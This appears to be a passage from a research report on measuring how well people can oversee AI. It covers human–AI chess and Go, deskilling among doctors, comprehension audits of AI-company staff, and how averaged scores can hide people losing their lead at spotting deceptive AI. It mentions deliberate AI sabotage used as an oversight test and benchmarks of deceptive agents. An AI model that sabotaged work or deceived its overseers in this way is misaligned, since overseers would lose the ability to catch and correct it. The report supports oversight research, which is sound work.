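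According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), teams of humans and chess programs, known as centaurs, at first outperformed the best humans and the best machines in a series of "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, even though the programs were already superhuman. Players reported knowing where they were better than their program and where it was better. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, adds that skill at directing several engines could make up for weaker chess. The review concludes that as machines improve, the human contribution can move to another part of the work instead of disappearing.

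That contribution became much harder to see in correspondence chess, where games last for months and the rules allow engines. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87% of the games in the final of the 28th world championship were drawn. Two players drew all 16 of their games. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

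Edwards gives examples, from before engines used neural networks, of a person's research finding winning moves that the engines had missed. Now that engines use them, Edwards thinks the main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. This is one champion's account, based on selected games, but the draws support it.

The draws are also a case of saturation. When both players have engines that hardly ever lose, we can no longer tell from the results how much either person adds. Each may add nothing, or too little to win a game. Tournaments between people with engines can't distinguish these cases, because no engine plays alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises the possibility that human input which once helped becomes neutral or even harmful as the machine gets stronger. Testing this would require matches between an engine with a human partner and the same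 engine alone.

*Modeling the Centaur* tried something similar with simulated teams. It paired Maia, a program that imitates human moves, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing. The pair could do much better than either program alone if the right one was chosen in each position. A chess expert found only a small part of these opportunities, and a neural network without chess expertise found more. So a weaker player may still contribute to a team, but a person may not be the best judge of when to use its moves.

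### What people learn from stronger programs

Studying a superhuman program can also make people more accurate when they later work without it. The best long record comes from Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. In each position, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The smaller the difference, the better the human move.

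The quality of Go play changed little for 66 years. It rose sharply after March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion, and after the release of other strong programs in 2017. The winning chances players lost per move shrank by about 1.1 percentage points for the move in each game that first departed from all known sequences, and by about 0.6 points for the other moves. The study covered the first 60 moves of each game. Each player makes 30 of them, so 0.6 points a move comes to roughly 18 points.

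Players might only have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% improved as well.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99% of games had left all earlier sequences by move 21.
- Players also did better straight after an opponent made a move that KataGo would not have chosen, when a memorised sequence would have been of no further use.

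This is good evidence against memorising whole games, but weaker evidence against memorising local patterns, because a familiar corner arrangement can appear on a board that is new overall. The timing suggests that superhuman programs probably caused the improvement, though the study can't prove it.

The study compares Go players with one fixed program, KataGo, and shows that they narrowed their gap with it. An unaided group makes this comparison possible. The study doesn't show whether players narrowed the gap with each new program as it came out.

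In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to directly teach people the ideas of AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman chess program. They searched its internal workings for concepts that were missing from human games and that another AI could learn, then chose positions that illustrated each concept. Four grandmasters solved one set of these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved a new set on the same concepts.

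| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the four players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. Nobody solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so the second set may have been easier. An answer counted as right only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, and players sometimes mentioned its move in their notes but rejected it, which counted as a mistake. The result suggests that top experts can learn some ideas from a superhuman system, but it took a research team to find ideas suitable for teaching.

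### Whether people lose skill when they rely on AI

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. They draw on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when something goes wrong. They also warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight affects the training of later models. Much of the evidence they review is about learning, writing or trusting AI. Few studies have measured people's unaided skill before and after they used AI at work.

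Colonoscopy is an exception. Software can highlight possible polyps during the examination, and hospitals record how often doctors find them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

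This result is worrying, but the study design was weak because patients may have differed between the two periods and there was no group of doctors who never used AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that followed each of 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 5,013 examinations.

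| Polyp found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After accounting for which doctor carried out each examination, the trial found no significant lasting gain or loss (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34, where 1 means no change). Experienced doctors did not change significantly in any phase.

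The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio after using AI was 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 in Norway. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ .07), and the studies counted slightly different things. The Norwegian interval, 0.76 to 1.12, is also consistent with a loss of about 5 points.

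The Norwegian trial was also small for the effect it was meant to detect. Pedersen and colleagues first planned on 688 examinations per phase at each level of experience, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. By the usual formula, detecting that rise within one group takes almost 1,400 examinations per phase, so 688 gives only about an even chance. They later increased the total, but the inexperienced doctors carried out only 476 examinations in the last phase. Those doctors also had about a year and a half more experience by then, which could hide a loss of skill. A group that worked without AI throughout would have shown how much improvement to expect without it.

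Learning with AI may affect people differently from adopting it later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with detection software did better in later independent examinations, though only six doctors took part. In programming, however, Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were worse at finding faults.

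### How fast the models move

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 14 months later, in August 2025. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. On the WeirdML benchmark, a rise of that size corresponds to an increase in a model's expected score from about 22% to 59%. Models have improved further since then.

The two human improvements were measured on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared, and they also followed different patterns over time. Jain and colleagues' raters gained 7.6 points as the pool became more practised. Go players changed little for more than six decades, then improved once they had superhuman programs to learn from. Neither result is evidence that people's unaided skill will rise by a similar amount with every new model. If it doesn't, nearly all of the improvement that assisted overseers need will have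 to come from better tools.

Studies of people are also slow. The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and used only one version of its software. A study of overseers that took as long would report on a model its developer had since replaced several times. To be useful, each round has to start soon after a release, with items, participants and a scoring plan already in place.

### Auditing whether staff understand the work

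The pace matters most inside AI companies, where AI now does much of the research that produces the next model. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result but doesn't have to understand it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking for this with comprehension audits. Independent auditors with technical expertise choose and study a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained. They then call the staff responsible for it to a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps ninety minutes and run much like a thesis defence. The staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results showed. They may use AI to locate things in the material but not to answer questions.

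No one person has to know everything, but at least one staff member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The staff don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the staff can show they understand it. Repeated failures would bring wider restrictions.

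A few audits are enough to reveal a widespread problem. If a share $f$ of all work would fail and auditors pick $n$ pieces at random, then

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 audits when the failure rate is 25% and 90 audits when it is 5%.

Measuring a trend takes far more audits. Auditors would need about 200 in each period to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% with the same standards as before. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which two full-time auditors complete 22 audits in three months. At that rate, each period would last more than two years. They therefore also want auditors to record minor gaps in understanding, which should be more common than failures, so auditors could detect a change sooner.

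To measure a trend, auditors would have to report randomly chosen audits separately from those chosen because something looked wrong. Otherwise, if auditors got better at picking out problem cases, understanding would appear to decline. Auditors' standards could also drift, especially if they come to rely on AI when preparing. The proposal includes regular checks that auditors grade alike. Having current auditors regrade recordings of old meetings would serve the same purpose as anchor items.

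The work will also change. Bodkin and colleagues define a piece of work by its purpose, not its size, so one piece can include hundreds of runs by AI agents. As AI does more, a ninety-minute meeting will cover a smaller part of each piece, and the pass rate could stay steady while the amount of work that nobody understands grows.

No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues' analysis of code reviews in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects provides indirect evidence that they are needed. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level for code with no detected AI use, and to 36% of that level for code with signs of AI use.

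Reviewers seem to be spreading about as much effort as before over much more code. If the amount of code nearly tripled and comments per line fell by somewhat more than half, the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose slightly. But comments are only a rough sign of attention, and an even weaker sign of understanding.

Audits may change what they measure, since people who expect to explain their work have a reason to study it. Bodkin and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it means that a rising pass rate at an audited company wouldn't show what is happening at companies without audits.

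Passing an audit also doesn't show that staff would notice an error, because a team can explain a design correctly and still miss a fault that an AI put into it. Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed a more direct test, in which a company has an AI sabotage its research and checks whether its usual oversight catches it. Running the audit and the sabotage test on the same teams would show whether those who understand their work better also catch more of the sabotage.

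## Why one number can mislead when ability differs by domain

Anyone who repeats the measurement will want to sum up each round in one figure, such as the average assisted gap over all the items. Among models, one figure works fairly well. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and science questions too, so a single rating predicts most of its scores. Statisticians call the hidden quantity behind such a pattern a general factor. In the simplest version, the score of model $m$ on test $k$ is

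$$\text{score}_{mk} = a_k + \lambda_k\, g_m + e_{mk}$$

Here $a_k$ is the models' average score on the test, $g_m$ is the model's general ability relative to the average model, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly scores on the test depend on that ability, and $e_{mk}$ is the remainder. If the remainders are small, $g_m$ explains most of the variation among models.

Developers improve models with more computing power, more data and better training methods, which raise most skills at once. Combining tests into a single figure also makes good use of scarce data, because random errors on different tests partly cancel out. Epoch AI's capability index relies on both facts to rate a model that has been tested on only some of its benchmarks.

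Even among models, a single number describes ability imperfectly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it sets for employees.

### Why people may not fit the models' scale

A general factor explains differences among models, so it does not capture a weakness that all models share. Such a weakness is part of $a_k$, which drops out when researchers calculate the correlations between tests. These scores are invented.

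| | Coding | Spotting deception |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 75% | 50% |
| Model C | 90% | 60% |
| People | 70% | 65% |

The models' scores in the two domains are perfectly correlated, so one number per model describes them completely. But people's coding score would place them between models A and B, while their deception score would place them above model C. Averaged over both domains, model C leads people by 7.5 points. A developer who saw only that average might give both tasks to model C, although people still score higher on deception.

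Gor and colleagues looked for such differences in 2024 with the trivia players and AI systems described earlier. Their method, CAIMIRA, gives each test-taker an ability $s_k$ on several dimensions. Each question has a difficulty $d_k$ on every dimension and a set of weights $r_k$, adding up to 1, for how much each dimension matters to it:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \sum_k r_k\,(s_k - d_k)$$

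Suppose ability has two dimensions and all difficulties are 0. People have an ability of 2 on the first dimension and 0 on the second, and a model has the reverse. On a question that puts 90% of its weight on the first dimension, $x$ is 1.8 for people and 0.2 for the model, so people have an 86% chance of being right and the model has a 55% chance. Reversing the weights reverses the chances. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, people and the model would each score about 70%, and the test would show no gap.

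The researchers chose five dimensions because adding more barely improved the predictions. The software found the dimensions from the answers and the questions' wording, and the researchers named each one based on the kinds of questions that depended on it.

| Dimension | What the questions ask for | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Identifying something from vague, indirect clues | People |
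| History and events | Connecting people, places and events | Large language models, often ahead of people |
| Scientific facts | Specialist concepts | People and large language models |
| Cultural records | Well-known facts about who did what | Fairly easy for most |
| Complex semantics | Popular events described in complicated sentences | Systems that search Wikipedia |

This table describes models from 2024 and earlier, so it isn't a reliable guide to what people are better at now. Gor and colleagues write that people surpassed GPT-4 Turbo on vague clues, but also that it matched individual players on complex questions of this kind. Fifteen of the 20 human test-takers in the analysis were groups, so some of people's lead may have come from voting. The questions had been public since 2011, and models may have seen them in training.

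People and models sometimes find the same problems hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on 160 problems that involve finding the most plausible explanation. The share of models that solved a problem correlated strongly with the share of people who did (r = 0.67, after controlling for problem length). People were right 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, and 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed.

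That result supports using one number within a single kind of task. It doesn't show whether one number can also cover tasks as different as checking facts and spotting deception, because all 160 problems tested the same kind of reasoning. The result is also discouraging for oversight of that kind of reasoning, since people were close to guessing on the problems where models most needed correcting.

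### Judging research proposals

In 2026, people were still better than AI models at choosing between proposals for AI safety research. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models had to pick which of two proposals an experienced safety researcher preferred. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

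At first, researchers agreed with one another about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% among judgments that a researcher was strongly confident about. Misreadings explained 17% of the disagreements, different expectations about what would work explained 23%, and different views of what makes research valuable explained 21%. For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points, limiting how often any proposal could appear. Other researchers would pick the preferred proposal in these pairs an estimated 77% of the time.

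Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60%, which was 17 points below people. The weakest model scored about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

The 60% averages very different results. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the 60%, the model was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, far worse than guessing. On those pairs, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the human lead may therefore come from a bias that developers could correct.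 But if Fable 5 had guessed on those pairs, its overall accuracy would have been about 65%, still well below the estimate for people.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The answer key for each pair is also one researcher's opinion, so "accuracy" for people means agreeing with colleagues from the same two research programmes. A model with better judgment than all ten researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both might have scored differently with more time and better resources.

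A model with great general ability can also show poor judgment in everyday use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index, solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants.

### How an average can hide a lost lead

In this invented example, researchers measure the assisted gap in three domains and repeat the test a year later. A positive gap means the model outperforms assisted people.

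| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | +20 points | +8 points |
| Coding | +10 points | +4 points |
| Spotting deception | −6 points | +9 points |
| Average | +8 points | +7 points |

Assisted people gained on the model in fact-checking and coding but lost their lead in spotting deception, where they went from 6 points ahead to 9 behind. The average gap hides this loss because it narrowed by a point, which suggests a slight gain. If the company had relied on people to catch deceptive behaviour because they were better at it than the model, it no longer has that reason to do so.

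The apparent progress depends on counting the three domains equally. If spotting deception has a weight of $w$ and each of the others has a weight of 1, the averages are

$$\frac{30-6w}{2+w} \;\text{ in round 1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{12+9w}{2+w} \;\text{ in round 2}$$

These are equal when $w = 1.2$. For anyone who gives spotting deception more than 1.2 times the weight of fact-checking or coding, the average gap has widened. At three times the weight, the gap grows from 2.4 points to 7.8.

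The average gap can also change if the mix of work shifts between domains, even when the gap within each domain stays at its round 1 value.

| | Gap in both rounds | Share of items, round 1 | Share of items, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | +20 points | 50% | 20% |
| Coding | +10 points | 30% | 30% |
| Spotting deception | −6 points | 20% | 50% |
| Average over all items | | +11.8 points | +4.0 points |

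The average falls by 7.8 points because more of the items come from the domain where people are ahead. It would still fall, to 6.0 points, if people had lost 2 points in every domain. That would be Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

Researchers can separate the two effects with

$$\text{change in average} = \sum_k \bar{w}_k\,\Delta G_k + \sum_k \bar{G}_k\,\Delta w_k$$

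where $G_k$ is the gap in domain $k$, $w_k$ is its share of the items, $\Delta$ is the change between rounds and a bar means the average of the two rounds. In the version where people lose 2 points everywhere, the first sum is +2, the real change, and the second is −7.8, the effect of the mix. Anchor items avoid the problem because their mix never changes. Fresh items don't, since researchers draw them from current work, and people use each new model for different things.

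The mix of datasets also affects the average within a single round. In the data from Shi and colleagues, a cultural-knowledge dataset has 1,227 items and SHADE-Arena, a test of spotting deceptive AI agents, has 106, so the cultural-knowledge dataset gets almost 12 times as much weight in the pooled average. The effect of help also varied widely by dataset. Candidate answers raised accuracy on a bias test by over 30 points, while the overall average fell by 0.8 points. The slope also differed across Engels and colleagues' oversight games, with overseers gaining faster than opponents in one and more slowly in another.

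### Average and consistent performance

Averaging over repeated attempts also hides how consistently a model answers each question. A model that averages 97% over five attempts could be right every time on 97% of the questions and wrong every time on the rest. It could also have a 97% chance of being right on every question, in which case it would get all five attempts right on only $0.97^5 \approx 86\%$ of them.

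The choice of measure can change who scores higher. Suppose people score 90% by either measure, and a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. The model would lead by 7 points on single attempts, but if all five attempts had to be right, its score would fall to about 86% and it would trail by 4. People's answers vary too, so a fair comparison would also require people to be right on all five attempts.

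*EarthRecord* (2026) tests how well AI agents interpret satellite images of changing land. Each model answered 226 questions three times, and the paper reports enough detail to separate the mistakes a model makes every time from those it makes only sometimes. The two percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Right on average | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
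|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 13 questions | 20 questions |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.9% | 81.0% | 28 questions | 15 questions |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.9% | 81.4% | 11 questions | 31 questions |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 18.6% | 100 questions | 84 questions |

Sonnet 5.5 scored 3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on average but answered one fewer question correctly all three times. An overseer would also have to check the two models differently. Asking Sonnet the same question again would expose many of its mistakes, because its answers often change. Compared with Sonnet, GPT-6.1 Sol has twice as many questions it never gets right, and if it gives the same wrong answer each time, asking again won't reveal the mistake. Consistency also varied by type of question. For the six leading models, requiring all three answers to be right lowered scores by 6.8 points on mapping questions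 and 2.4 points on questions the agents could answer by calculation.

### Ways of reporting the gap

Instead of using a plain average, researchers can report the gap for each domain, weight errors by the harm they do, or report only the worst domain.

#### A profile by domain

Of these, only a profile would show directly that people had lost their lead in spotting deception. It also needs the most data. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 2-point change takes about 6,300 independent judgments per group, so a profile with eight domains would need about 50,000 from assisted people in every round. With fewer, much of the variation between domains will be noise.

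Whoever builds a profile also has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins. A profile could report *TASTE* as one domain, in which Fable 5 scored 60%, or as two domains with very different results, one for each kind of proposal pair. Combining both kinds under "research judgment" would average those results and hide the difference between them.

#### An average weighted by harm

Weighting by harm requires more than the gap. For each domain, researchers need the number of items $n$, the prevalence of errors $\pi$, the overseers' hit rate $h$ and the harm $c$ that one missed error does:

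$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_k n_k\,\pi_k\,(1-h_k)\,c_k$$

Here is an invented example for 1,000 items.

| | Items | Errors | Hit rate | Missed errors | Harm of each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 700 | 70 | 60% | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| Coding | 280 | 14 | 50% | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| Spotting deception | 20 | 1 | 40% | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |

Deception accounts for less than 2% of the missed errors but almost half of the harm. Raising a domain's hit rate by 10 points would prevent 10 units of harm in deception and 7 in each of the other domains. This comparison helps a company that can afford only one assistant for all its overseers and must trade gains in one domain against losses in another.

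The total depends heavily on the harm figures, which are the least certain numbers in the table. Deception makes up 9% of the total if a missed deception does 10 units of harm, and 90% if it does 1,000. Two people who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about whether oversight has improved, so researchers should publish the hit rates and let readers apply their own weights. With a weighted total, enough small gains in fact-checking can also offset a worse hit rate for deception, and some people would reject that tradeoff whatever the weights.

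#### The worst domain

Reporting the gap in the worst domain rules out that kind of trade. But in the example with three gaps, it would have shown more progress than the plain average did. The worst gap was 20 points in round 1, in fact-checking, and 9 points in round 2, in spotting deception. The figure more than halved because it started from a large gap in a fairly harmless domain, even though people lost the lead that may have mattered most.

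The domain with the largest measured gap also tends to look worse than it is, because measurement error is partly why it ranks worst. If ten domains have exactly the same true gap and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the largest measured gap will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Splitting the work into more domains increases this bias. Measuring the worst domain again with fresh items and new participants removes this bias.

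#### Decisions that need a threshold

Many decisions don't need a single figure. A profile is enough to decide where to assign the most skilled overseers, which tools to improve, or which kinds of item an AI judge can handle alone. For other decisions, the measurements have to lead to a yes or a no, such as whether a company releases a model or lets it change important code without human review.

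That doesn't require an average. A company can set a separate limit $t_k$ for the gap in each domain and go ahead only if

$$\max_k\,(G_k - t_k) \le 0$$

which means that no domain exceeds its own limit. The limits can be stricter where missed errors do more harm. Suppose they are 15 points for fact-checking, 5 for coding and 0 for spotting deception. In round 1 of the example, the model fails on fact-checking and coding. In round 2 it passes both and fails on deception. The answer is no both times, and it comes with the reason.

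Requiring a model to pass in every domain makes false alarms more likely as the number of domains grows. If a model that should pass has an independent 5% chance of failing each of ten domains by chance, it will fail at least one about 40% of the time. Larger samples reduce this risk. Repeating the test in any domain the model fails also helps, provided the company fixes the number of repeats beforehand. Otherwise it could keep testing until the model passed.
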